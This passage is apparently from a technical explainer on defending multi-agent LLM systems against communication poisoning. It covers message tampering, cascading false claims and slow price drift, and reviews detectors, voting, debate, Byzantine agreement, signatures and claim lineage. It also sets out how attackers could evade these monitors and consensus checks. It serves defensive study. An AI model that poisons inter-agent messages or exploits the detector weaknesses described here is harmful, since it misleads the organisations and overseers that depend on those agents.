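The first row gives the average number of reports between false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, also gives 465 for these CUSUM settings, or about 15 months at one report a day. The two tests produce false alarms at similar rates, but CUSUM detects a 2% drift about four times as quickly, after 10 reports rather than 44. The price would be roughly 22% too high after 10 reports and would have more than doubled after 44.

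False alarms are more common with the original 8% threshold. If the test detects both rises and falls, the average number of reports between false alarms is about e^b − b − 1, where b is the threshold in standard deviations plus 1.166. This approximation, by the statistician David Siegmund, gives 469 reports for the 10% threshold, close to the published 465, and 169 for the 8% threshold. At 169 reports, the company would have a false alarm about every five and a half months, or half as often if it tested only for rises.

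A 1% drift never sets off the alarm when prices are otherwise steady. When prices fluctuate, random rises sometimes push the total over the threshold, and the drift makes this happen sooner, after an average of 38 reports. By then the price would be about 46% too high.

These run lengths assume that daily price changes are independent of each other, which isn't true of real prices during a shortage. An alarm is therefore a good reason to check the catalogue, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it.

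CUSUM also needs a series of numbers to add up. Daily price reports provide one, but the forged bankruptcy report arrives only once. Detecting its effects requires looking at what the agents do next, or at how their messages differ from one another.

### Reading an agent's whole log

One way to use more context is to examine a series of an agent's actions together. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, September 2026) presents a detector that reads the log of a single agent, including its tool calls, its stated reasons and the results it received. The detector then decides whether an attacker took over the agent, and labels the step where the attack entered and the steps it corrupted.

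DriftNet is small, with fewer than two million trained parameters on top of an existing model that turns the text of each step into an embedding. It also checks whether the agent sent anything to people or web addresses outside the user's known contacts, which helps because forwarding a document to a colleague and leaking it to a stranger can look the same in the text.

The researchers tested DriftNet on 1,722 synthetic logs of agents handling email, banking, web browsing, programming or medical tasks. Of these logs, 775 contained a successful attack. The researchers compared DriftNet with a simple detector that counted warning signs, such as outside recipients and words from a list of 26 suspicious terms, and ignored the order of the steps. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught.

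| What the agent did after the attack entered | Simple detector | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Served the attacker until the end | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Served the attacker for one or two steps, then recovered | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Continued its normal work and acted on the attack later | 17.1% | 93.2% |

DriftNet also had fewer false alarms. In 218 logs, an agent had read a malicious instruction but refused to follow it. The simple detector flagged 17.0% of these logs, while DriftNet flagged none. DriftNet's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.983, compared with 0.678 for the simple detector.

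The largest gains came in cases where only one or two harmful steps were hidden among normal ones. This supports reading the whole log, but DriftNet also has much better information about the meaning of each step, and the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. Testing DriftNet on each step alone would have separated the two.

In 9 of the 12 attacks it missed, the step where the attack supposedly entered contained no readable malicious instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this at least partly to faults in the synthetic data. The false price in the earlier example contains no malicious instruction either, so the high scores may not carry over to communication poisoning.

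Several other features of the test probably made detection easier than it would be in real use. One language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, generated all the logs, and none had more than 11 steps. The names and companies in a log were also clues to the answer, since a method that only looked up which fictional user a log belonged to was right 86.9% of the time. No attacker tried to adapt to the detector.

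Successful attacks appeared in 45% of the test logs, far more than a company would expect in its own logs. DriftNet wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the logs without a successful attack. If only one log in a thousand contained a successful attack, about 6% of DriftNet's alarms would be real, even if it performed as well as it did in the test.

### Comparing agents with one another

A graph detector examines the messages of many agents together. It models the system as a network, with agents as points and messages as links, turns the messages into embeddings, and looks for outliers among the agents. Software can then cut a suspicious agent's links before the next round.

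Wang and colleagues published a detector called G-Safeguard in February 2025. They trained it on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labelled, and tested it on five language models from 2024. In a star network of agents running on DeepSeek-V3, 24.7% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers to common-sense questions in the opening round. After three more rounds, this rose to 74.4% without the detector but only 29.1% with it. The detector also worked in larger systems than those it was trained on. With 65 agents, it reduced the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%.

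When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced attacks through their tools, however, more of them misbehaved with the detector than without it in all four topologies. The researchers also acknowledge that the detector can act only after some agents are compromised. It might stop the finance agent from hearing about the bankruptcy, but the planning agent would already have read the forged report.

A detector that learns from labelled attacks may also fail against new types. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) tested this by measuring how well a detector ranked attackers above honest agents, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. One such detector, G-Safeguard, scored at least 93 on the types of attack it was trained on. When trained only on malicious prompts, it scored between 60 and 64 on attacks that planted false memories.

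Their own detector, BlindGuard, trains only on normal conversations. It adds random noise to the embeddings of honest messages to create artificial outliers, then learns to distinguish these from the unaltered messages. On the same unfamiliar attacks, it scored between 73 and 79. Its scores ranged from about 60 to 94 across the main tests with GPT-4o-mini agents, so it gave up some accuracy on known attacks to handle unknown ones better.

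The test also gave the detectors a considerable advantage. Each system contained exactly three compromised agents, and each detector flagged the three most suspicious agents. A company doesn't know how many of its agents are compromised, and on most days probably none are. On those days, a detector that always flagged three agents would cut off three honest ones.

BlindGuard treats an agent as suspicious if its messages differ from those of the others, so in a cascade it could flag the wrong agents. Suppose seven of ten agents repeat the bankruptcy claim and three don't. Two messages that agree about the claim have a similarity of 0.9, and two that disagree have a similarity of 0.5. An agent that repeats the claim then has an average similarity of 0.77 to the other nine, while one that doesn't has an average of 0.59. The detector would flag the three agents that did not repeat the false claim.

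*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) adds time to the network by treating each agent in each round as a separate point. Its detector learns to reconstruct the normal pattern of messages and links, and removes the agent that fits it worst. Of the three, only *GUARDIAN* directly tests tampering between agents. In its experiments, groups of four agents answered 100 questions from each of several tests while randomly chosen links between them were tampered with.

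For agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accuracy on MMLU under this attack was 78.2% in an ordinary debate and 83.7% with GUARDIAN. On harder mathematics problems, the figures were 51.1% and 78.4%. DyLAN, another framework for agent discussions, reached 81.2% and 76.3% without a special defence, so GUARDIAN's lead over it was only 2.5 and 2.1 points. That lead was larger with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, and one point or less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

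Graph detectors judge messages by their embeddings, so they also have trouble with false messages that resemble honest ones. Zhang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN against such messages, using three language models and three sets of questions. G-Safeguard did better than no defence in six of the nine combinations, sometimes only slightly, and GUARDIAN did better in two. In the worst case, with LLaMA-3.1-8B on BBH, accuracy fell from 38.3% without a defence to 23.3% with G-Safeguard and 20.2% with GUARDIAN. The researchers suggest that the detectors sometimes removed honest messages and left the attacker's in place. The same researchers were promoting their own confidence-based method, so an independent test would be useful.

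To catch tampering in transit, the detector has to read the messages the planning agent received, because the market agent's log shows the correct price of 100 and no sign of a problem. Even then, the detector would probably attribute the false report to the market agent, because the report carries that agent's name. If the software then cut the market agent's links, the planning agent would stop receiving false prices, but it would also lose its only source of true ones.

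## Why agreement among agents does not confirm a claim

A company can use a consensus check instead of looking for the false message. The check accepts a result only if enough agents agree on it. In the purchasing system, the software might release an emergency order only if most of the agents agree that the supplier has gone bankrupt. OWASP recommends consensus checks for critical decisions as a defense against communication poisoning.

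Consensus checks take several forms. In a majority vote, each agent gives an answer and software counts them. In a debate, the agents first read one another's answers and may change their own. A judging agent reads several answers and picks one. A multiple-approval rule lets an action go ahead only if certain agents all consent. Byzantine agreement protocols, which are much older than LLM agents, are fixed procedures for exchanging messages that let honest participants reach the same decision even if some others lie.

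### Five independent agents

Suppose five agents judge whether a claim is true, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The majority is therefore wrong only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent. With nine agents, the majority would be right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. It requires that each voter be right more often than wrong, and that one voter's mistake not make another's more likely. Five clerks who each looked into the supplier's finances separately would roughly meet these conditions, but five agents that read the same report may not.

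### Five agents and one altered message

Now suppose that all five agents read the same altered message, and each believes it with probability 0.7. The probability that at least three believe it is 84%, so the majority is wrong more often than a single agent, which would be wrong 70% of the time. With nine voters, the majority would be wrong 90% of the time. Voting favors whichever answer each agent is more likely to give, so it would help if the message were less convincing. If each of the five believed it with probability 0.3, the majority would be wrong only 16% of the time.

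A company could easily miss in its own tests that majority voting can help an attacker. Suppose an attacker alters 10% of the reports, and each agent misjudges 70% of those and 20% of the others. A single agent is then wrong 25% of the time and a majority of five agents judging independently only 14%, so voting looks like a clear improvement. But the attacker's success rate on altered reports rises from 70% to about 84%, and those reports now cause about 62% of the remaining errors.

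The result also depends on how many voters read the altered message. The table uses assumed error rates of 70% for each agent that reads it and 20% for each of the others.

| Agents that read the altered message | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 1 of 5 | 13% |
| 2 of 5 | 28% |
| 3 of 5 | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 70% |
| 5 of 5 | 84% |

Voting protects fairly well against an attacker on one agent's link, but does little against one who controls a message broker or shared board that supplies all five agents.

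The company could require all five agents to approve. The altered message would then get through only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but a true report that each agent accepts with probability 0.8 would get through just 33% of the time. The 17% figure is also correct only if the agents decide independently. Five copies of one language model that read the same text may well give the same answer, which would move the figure back towards 70%.

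### Errors that language models share

An obvious remedy is to run the agents on different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such models differ by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. It compared each pair among 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and each pair among 71 models on about 14,000 from another.

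When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% on the second, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has stated any connection between the models.

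Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would mislead every model, and a mistake in the answer key would mark the same correct answer wrong for all of them. Whatever the cause, a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share.

Suppose each of the five agents in the first calculation is still right 80% of the time, but they all fail together on 10% of questions and err independently on the rest. The majority is then right 89% of the time instead of 94%. Adding more agents can't raise this above 90%, because they all fail on the same tenth of the questions.

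Shared errors also make an agent a worse judge of other agents' answers. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It overrated models from its own company most. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it had answered the same question incorrectly.

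These models answered ordinary questions with no attacker present. Models may differ more in whether they accept a forged message, as they did in the AgentLAB tests of gradual attacks. But today's component price isn't in any model's training data, so if all five agents read a price of 104, they have no basis for disagreeing.

### Majorities that exist before the vote

Slow degradation misleads all the agents in the same way. After the 15 reports in the earlier price attack, the agents' price history ends at 135, while the component still costs 100. The next report gives a price of 137, and the company asks five agents whether this is normal. All five compare it with the same history and say yes.

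Asking the agents for numerical estimates would make their agreement look even more convincing. If each agent estimates the price with an independent error of about 3, the average of five estimates has a typical error of about 1.3. But that error is measured from 135, the price they have all read, rather than from the true price. The estimates would be just as close together if the history were correct, so their closeness is no evidence that the history is correct.

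A cascade can also produce a majority before anyone votes. By the time the company asks about the bankruptcy, the planning, scheduling and finance agents have all accepted it. If the only other voters are the market agent and the approving agent, the claim wins by at least three votes to two. The market agent might object that it never reported a bankruptcy. Its objection should count for more than the other votes, because they depend on a report it supposedly made, but a simple count weights all five equally.

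If the company had asked for a second opinion when the forged report arrived, only the planning agent would have read it, and the other agents could have answered without having seen it. A vote taken an hour later mostly measures how far the claim has spread.

### Altered votes and approvals

Votes are messages too, so an attacker on the link that carries them can change them. Without interference, the majority of the five independent agents is right 94% of the time. If the attacker makes one vote wrong, this falls to 82%, because three of the other four agents have to be right. With two altered votes it falls to 51%, and with three it falls to zero. An attacker who controls the program that counts the votes can announce a false result without altering any of them.

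An attacker can prevent a decision just by dropping votes. If an action needs three of five votes in favour, an attacker who blocks three voters can stop it indefinitely.

OWASP describes several ways to abuse approvals without changing the number counted. In one scenario, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent payment through several low-privilege agents, whose partial approvals replace a manual check. In another, an attacker passes a request back and forth between agents until one grants it, assuming another has already checked it. Each approval is genuine, but none of the agents has examined the whole request.

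### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Computer scientists studied dishonest voters long before LLM agents existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and if the general who gives the order is loyal, they must follow that order.

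With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. A group therefore needs at least 3B + 1 generals to tolerate B traitors, which means at least four for one traitor and seven for two.

An example with three agents shows why the limit exists. Suppose the market agent tells the planning and finance agents either to buy or to wait. The planning agent is told to buy, but the finance agent claims it was told to wait. The planning agent can't tell whether the market agent gave two different orders or the finance agent is lying, because it receives the same messages in both cases. Since the market agent might be honest, the planning agent has to follow its order and buy. But if the market agent did give two different orders, the finance agent faces the same uncertainty and has to follow its own order to wait, so the two honest agents act differently.

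Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. The market agent sends its price to the three others, and each of them forwards what it received to the other two. Each receiver then has three values and uses the most common one. If one receiver lies, the other two still have two correct copies each. If the market agent lies and sends 100 to two agents and 140 to the third, all three end up with 100, 100 and 140, and choose 100. If it sends three different prices, they all use a default agreed beforehand. In a later note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport recalls that Shostak found the solution for four and Pease extended it to larger groups.

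Unforgeable signatures relax the limit. If the market agent signs its orders, the finance agent can't misquote them, and the others can compare any contradictory orders and see that the market agent lied. Three agents are then enough to tolerate one liar, and larger groups can tolerate any number. But if the agents then vote on their own opinions, the honest ones still have to outnumber the liars to be sure of winning.

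The unsigned version also assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that receivers know who sent them. Communication poisoning breaks these assumptions. A cautious designer can count an agent as a traitor if an attacker could change its outgoing messages. But one gateway may carry every agent's messages, and an attacker who controls it could then act as all seven agents in a system that can tolerate only two traitors.

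Anand and Pappas (2026) explain in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that if some agents can't write to each other directly, the network must also stay connected after any 2B agents are removed. Removing one agent from the middle of a chain disconnects it, so the purchasing chain can't tolerate a single traitor, however many honest agents the company adds to it.

Even when all the conditions hold, these protocols guarantee only that the honest receivers agree on a value, which may be false. Suppose a gateway changes the market agent's price from 100 to 104 in all three copies. The three receivers compare their copies, find no contradiction and agree on 104. The protocol has worked as designed, and it would also produce agreement on a false price if the market agent had honestly copied one from a web page.

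### LLM agents in Byzantine tests

Under the theorem for honest majorities, a suitable procedure exists, but agents prompted to reach agreement won't necessarily follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents running on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small models from 2025. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

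The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number, yet only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a dishonest agent succeeded. The larger model succeeded more often than the smaller one (67.4% against 15.8%), and groups of 4 succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Warning the agents that some of them might be dishonest lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

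The researchers then added between one and four dishonest agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Success fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time, and they rarely stopped with an invalid result. This happened even though the dishonest agents had to send everyone the same message, which ruled out the trick in the three-agent example. The study tested only one attack strategy and one family of models, so stronger models might agree more reliably. If they don't, an attacker could block a decision just by joining the discussion, much as in OWASP's scenario about artificial disagreement.

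Ordinary software can do part of this work better. In June 2026, Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model from 2024. In theory, such a group can reach agreement despite up to seven dishonest agents, but the agents often failed to agree even when far fewer were dishonest. The researchers then added a classical filter. If there may be B dishonest agents, the filter removes the B highest and B lowest proposals before each agent reads the rest.

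With the filter, the groups agreed almost every time. When the researchers set it for six dishonest agents but there were actually none, two or four, agreement was 100% in each case, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without the filter. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

The test suited the filter, because the dishonest agents pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that false values inside the honest range could evade it. The filter still limits how far a single false price can distort the result. If four agents independently find prices of 99, 100, 101 and 102, and an attacker makes the fifth report 140, removing one value from each end leaves 100, 101 and 102. Whatever false price the attacker chooses, the remaining values stay within the range of the honest ones. But if the attacker has already shifted the prices that all five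 agents read, all five reports are false, and the filter leaves three of them in place.

### Debate with misinformed agents

A debate might do better than a vote because agents can explain their reasons. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this without dishonest agents in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents discussed questions of common sense, factual knowledge or moral judgment after some of them had read a passage supporting a wrong answer. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

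To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of misinformed answers. Without this comparison, a debate can look robust because two correct agents outvote one that is wrong.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. The group appeared robust because the other agents' votes diluted the misinformed agent's vote, as in the table of exposed voters above.

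Debate was more useful when two or all three agents were misinformed. In those cases, debate followed by a vote beat voting without discussion by up to 24 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. For Llama-3.3-70B the benefit was less consistent, and on common-sense questions debate did worse than voting without discussion. Even after debate, three agents that had all read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read it.

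Agents that disagreed with a misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than any other dissenter's. But misinformed agents disagreed with the group more often. The others adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Speaking order matters even more if the last speaker's answer becomes the group's decision, which is how the study defined consensus. With one misinformed agent, every model was 6 to 13 points more accurate on moral questions when the agents voted after the debate than when they used consensus. With three misinformed agents, consensus did about as well as voting or slightly better. A company that expects at most a few false messages should therefore use a vote rather than let the last speaker decide.

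Becker and colleagues also tried two defences. The first was a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points for two of the models. The researchers think it came too late, since the agents had already stated their answers. The second defence, a single sentence warning the agents that the extra information might be unreliable, worked better. When all three agents were misinformed, it raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true.

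These results probably overstate the harm of an average falsehood, because the debates used only passages that GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, two of the three models tested, had judged misleading. They may also overstate how well agents would recover from a false report about a supplier, because agents can't check such a report against their own knowledge as they can a claim about common sense or morality.

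### Debate among honest agents

Debate can lower accuracy even if no agent has read anything false. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers twice. They compared the accuracy of the majority answer before and after the debate. The agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B), so the figures are of historical interest. The table shows results for some of the groups.

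| Group | Common sense | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

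On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in every group tested. Overall, more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way round. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Promising agents a reward for correct answers didn't reduce these switches.

This is a serious weakness if only the market agent has correct information. In a vote it would lose, but in a debate it might also adopt the other agents' answer, and the company would then see unanimous agreement.

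Mixing models helped in some cases. Debate raised the accuracy of the group with one of each model by 5.6 points on general knowledge and 3.4 on mathematics. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on the same general knowledge test, while the mixed group reached only 63.4% after debate. Adding weaker models for diversity lowered the group's initial accuracy, and debate recovered only part of the loss.

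### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is stronger evidence for a claim if the agents learned about it in different ways. Suppose the company has three market agents. One reads the supplier's catalogue, another asks a distributor, and the third requests a fresh quote. Each sends its price over its own link, and the software uses the middle value. If the attacker raises one price to 135 while the others remain at 100 and 101, the company uses 101. The slow attack also fails, and the growing gap between one agent's price and the other two shows which agent's price to investigate.

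If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each of the three links, the chance of controlling at least two is 2.8%. But if all three links pass through the same gateway, and the attacker has a 10% chance of controlling that gateway, the attacker controls either all the links or none, so the risk is 10%, the same as with one agent.

Agents should answer before they read one another's answers, so that a cascade can't influence their votes. Software should count the votes, and they need the same protection as any other message. OWASP therefore combines consensus checks with message authentication and encryption. It also advises companies to look for actions that one agent refused and another later approved.

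OWASP's advice on communication poisoning doesn't say that the approving agents should use separate sources, so a company could follow it by asking five agents about one forged report. OWASP does recommend "multi-source validation" against cascading hallucinations, and the same advice makes sense here.

Separate sources will sometimes disagree without an attack, for example when a distributor updates its prices a day late, so the company needs a rule for handling disagreements. Holding the order until a person has checked it prevents most bad purchases but lets an attacker cause delays by making one source disagree. A day's delay matters little for a component needed next month, but if the assembly line will stop tomorrow without it, the delay may be enough to harm the company even if nobody believes the false report.

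## Measures that limit tampering and contain false claims

Three market agents with separate sources help a company notice a false price, but they don't stop anyone from changing one. In Playbook 6 of its guide, which covers communication poisoning, OWASP advises companies to authenticate and encrypt every message between agents, let agents contact only those they need for their jobs, and set quotas on how much each agent can send or do. If an agent behaves suspiciously, companies should isolate it along with its message history and memory, and withdraw its privileges until someone reviews the case.

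Playbook 6 has little guidance on repairing the damage. OWASP puts its advice on tracing claims and restoring earlier data in Playbook 2, which covers memory poisoning and cascading hallucinations. A company needs both playbooks, because agents often save what they read in messages. Neither playbook reports how well its measures work.

### What a signed message exposes

To sign a message, the sender's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and processes it with a private key that only the sender has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing a single digit of the message changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. The private key should stay in software outside the model, because an agent could be tricked into revealing a key in its context.

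Suppose the market agent's software signs a report that contains the price of 100, the names of the sender and receiver, the purchasing task, sequence number 12 and the hash of report 11. If the gateway changes 100 to 104, the signature check fails. The attacker also can't forge a new report without the market agent's key.

The attacker can still resend report 8 with its valid signature, but the planning agent's software rejects it because it has already accepted a report with that number. If report 13 arrives before report 12, the software can detect from the numbers that report 12 is missing and wait for it. If report 12 was deleted, the software can detect the gap only after report 13 arrives. An attacker who blocks report 12 and every later report leaves no gap, so the software also needs an expected arrival time for each report.

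The hash of the previous message is useful when the sender is dishonest. A compromised market agent could sign two versions of report 12, sending the planning agent a price of 100 and the finance agent a price of 140. Report 13 can contain the hash of only one version, so if both agents receive the same report 13, one of them will notice a mismatch. The hashes also protect stored logs, because a replaced entry will no longer match the hash in the next one.

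| Signed part of the message | Change it exposes |
|---|---|
| Body | Alteration of the content |
| Sender | Forgery by someone without that agent's key |
| Receiver | Delivery to a different agent |
| Task | Reuse of a genuine message in another task |
| Sequence number | Replay, reordering, and deletion once a later message arrives |
| Hash of the previous message | A missing or replaced earlier message; two versions of one message |

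None of these fields shows whether a message was delayed. To detect delays, the receiver needs a signed time in each message and a limit on how old a message may be. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol with such a limit. The receiver rejects any message that is too old, and it remembers a random number from each recent message so that it can reject repeats. If it restarts and loses this record, it also rejects every message dated before the restart, so some honest messages will need to be resent.

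Signatures also help settle disputes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a receiver can use a signature to prove who sent a message, which matters if a buyer's agent and a seller's agent belong to different companies. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes recording message hashes on a blockchain so that neither company can secretly change the message history. The full text can stay in ordinary storage to save money.

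### Valid signatures on false content

A valid signature on a price of 104 shows that somebody with the market agent's key signed that number. The signature is still valid if the agent copied the price from a false web page or misread a correct one. Ghosh writes that a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie". *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) notes that authentication fails against an attacker who has a legitimate identity but exaggerates what its agent can do.

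In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both the protection and its limits. One agent read a request, such as a vendor contract with certain conditions, and listed the requirements. Two agents made proposals, and a fourth combined them into a decision. Each listed requirement included a quotation from the request and a rule that a program could use to check the decision.

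In one attack, a relay altered a requirement on its way to the other agents. In another, the attacker added a line to the request before the first agent wrote the list of requirements, so the software signed a list that was already wrong. The table shows how often the final decision violated one of the original requirements.

| Model | Altered in transit, unsigned | Altered in transit, signed | No attack, signed | Corrupted before signing, signed |
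|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Signing stopped all the violations caused by alteration in transit, but only because the system refused to act. None of the signed runs under this attack ended with a correct decision. An attacker at the gateway can therefore still stop the company from buying anything, but can't make it buy at the wrong price.

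Every violation in the last column came from a list that was wrong when the software signed it. Chen and colleagues designed automatic checks to run before signing, including one for whether the list left out any sentence that stated an obligation. On the recorded runs, the checks blocked every violation caused by the added line. But they also refused 45.8% of attack-free requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. The share of correct decisions fell by at most 8.3 percentage points, since many of the refused requests would have failed anyway. These results are a best case, because the researchers drew the checks' word lists from the same attack templates.

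Having another language model check the decision was much less effective than using a signature. When a relay had altered the requirements, systems with such a checker still violated the original requirements in 52.1% of runs with Qwen3-8B, 83.3% with gpt-oss-20b and 94.4% with gemma-4-12b. The checker compared the decision with the altered requirements and often found nothing wrong.

The cryptography itself adds almost no overhead. The checkable lists and repeated attempts added more, and the signed system used 51% more tokens than one with plain structured messages when Qwen3-8B agents worked without an attack.

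Ghosh's protocol adds evidence about whether a claim is true. A separate service records the agents' actions in a log that the agents can't edit. If an agent claims that a software test passed, it has to attach a record of that test, and its own report doesn't count as proof. The receiver classifies the claim as proven, unproven or failed.

In Ghosh's test, 712 of 926 messages were false. Ghosh's protocol accepted 10 of the false messages, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven, while ordinary A2A accepted all 712. The 10 that Ghosh's protocol accepted each cited a real event that was no longer relevant, such as a software test that had passed before someone changed the code. The comparison favors the new protocol because Ghosh built both the protocol and the test, and A2A was never meant to check such claims.

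The protocol can prove only that tests passed, that an agent wrote a file, that an agent reached a certain website, or that a person approved something. A record could show that the market agent visited the supplier's catalogue, but not that it reported the price correctly. The company also has to protect the recording service, since anyone who steals the service's key can invent records and sign messages as any agent.

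### When an agent summarises a signed message

The market agent's signature covers the exact text of its report. The approving agent receives only the planning agent's advice, so it can't use that signature to check the advice. If the planning agent signs its advice, the approving agent can confirm who wrote it, but not whether 104 was the price in the original report.

The planning agent can attach the signed report to its advice. Ordinary software can then check the report's signature and check that its price matches the one in the advice before the approving agent reads either document. The comparison works well for numbers but less well for a sentence such as "the supplier may have difficulty delivering in July", which an honest agent could shorten in several ways. Attachments also make messages longer, and the report may contain details that the approving agent shouldn't see.

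Summarizing messages can do harm even without an attacker. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, decisions based on free-text messages violated a requirement in 62.5% of runs. The rate was 75.0% when another agent first shortened the message to at most 120 words. For unsigned messages with labelled fields, it was 56.2% with or without shortening. Software rejected only about 2% of the signed lists after they passed through the shortening agent, so that agent must have left nearly all of them unchanged.

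### Tracing five agreeing agents to one report

Claim lineage is a record of the source and earlier messages a claim came from. Suppose five agents say that the supplier is bankrupt. The finance agent's record points to messages from the scheduling and planning agents, and the scheduling agent's record also points to the planning agent. The other agents' records lead to the planning agent too. The planning agent's own record leads to a single report in the market agent's name, so all five claims come from one source.

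A consensus check could therefore count original sources instead of agents. If the company requires two sources, the bankruptcy claim fails the check no matter how many agents repeat it. Someone still has to decide what counts as a separate source. Two market agents that read the same news article would look like two sources unless their records included the article.

A missing signature would show that the report was forged, but lineage alone wouldn't, since the trail ends with the market agent's name. The lineage record may also be incomplete, because software can log which messages an agent received but has to infer which of them the agent relied on.

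### The March 2026 study of lineage

Xie and colleagues built a defence on this idea in the study whose propagation model and attack results are described earlier. In each round of that model, an agent adopts a false claim with probability β from each sender that holds it, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. The model predicted the share of agents that repeated a meaningless codeword to within about 3 or 4 percentage points in a star, chain or complete network. When the researchers fitted it to logs of real attacks on all six frameworks (LangChain, MetaGPT, AutoGen, CAMEL, CrewAI and LangGraph), the typical error was about 17 points. The model is therefore accurate enough to show roughly how a cascade grows, but not to set precise limits for a real system.

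One defence is a program that intercepts every message between agents, splits it into separate claims and compares each with the claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from those, the program passes it on. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns the message to its sender for correction, along with the conflicting evidence. If the contradiction remains after a limited number of attempts, the program removes the claim. It also records each claim's source, time and relation to other claims.

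Claims that neither follow from the confirmed ones nor contradict them are harder to handle. In Speed mode, the program forwards them marked as uncertain. In Balanced mode, it also checks those from influential agents, such as a coordinator, against a knowledge base. In Strict mode, it checks all of them. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, split the messages and helped judge the evidence.

The researchers tested the defence on MetaGPT for the chain topology, AutoGen for the complete network and LangGraph for the star. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of tasks, when the attacker presented the false claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix. The figures without a defence come from a separate set of runs.

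| Framework and presentation | No defence | Speed | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, company policy | 99.4% | 15.0% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| MetaGPT, security fix | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, company policy | 98.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, security fix | 98.9% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| LangGraph, company policy | 100% | 41.7% | 14.2% | 15.0% |
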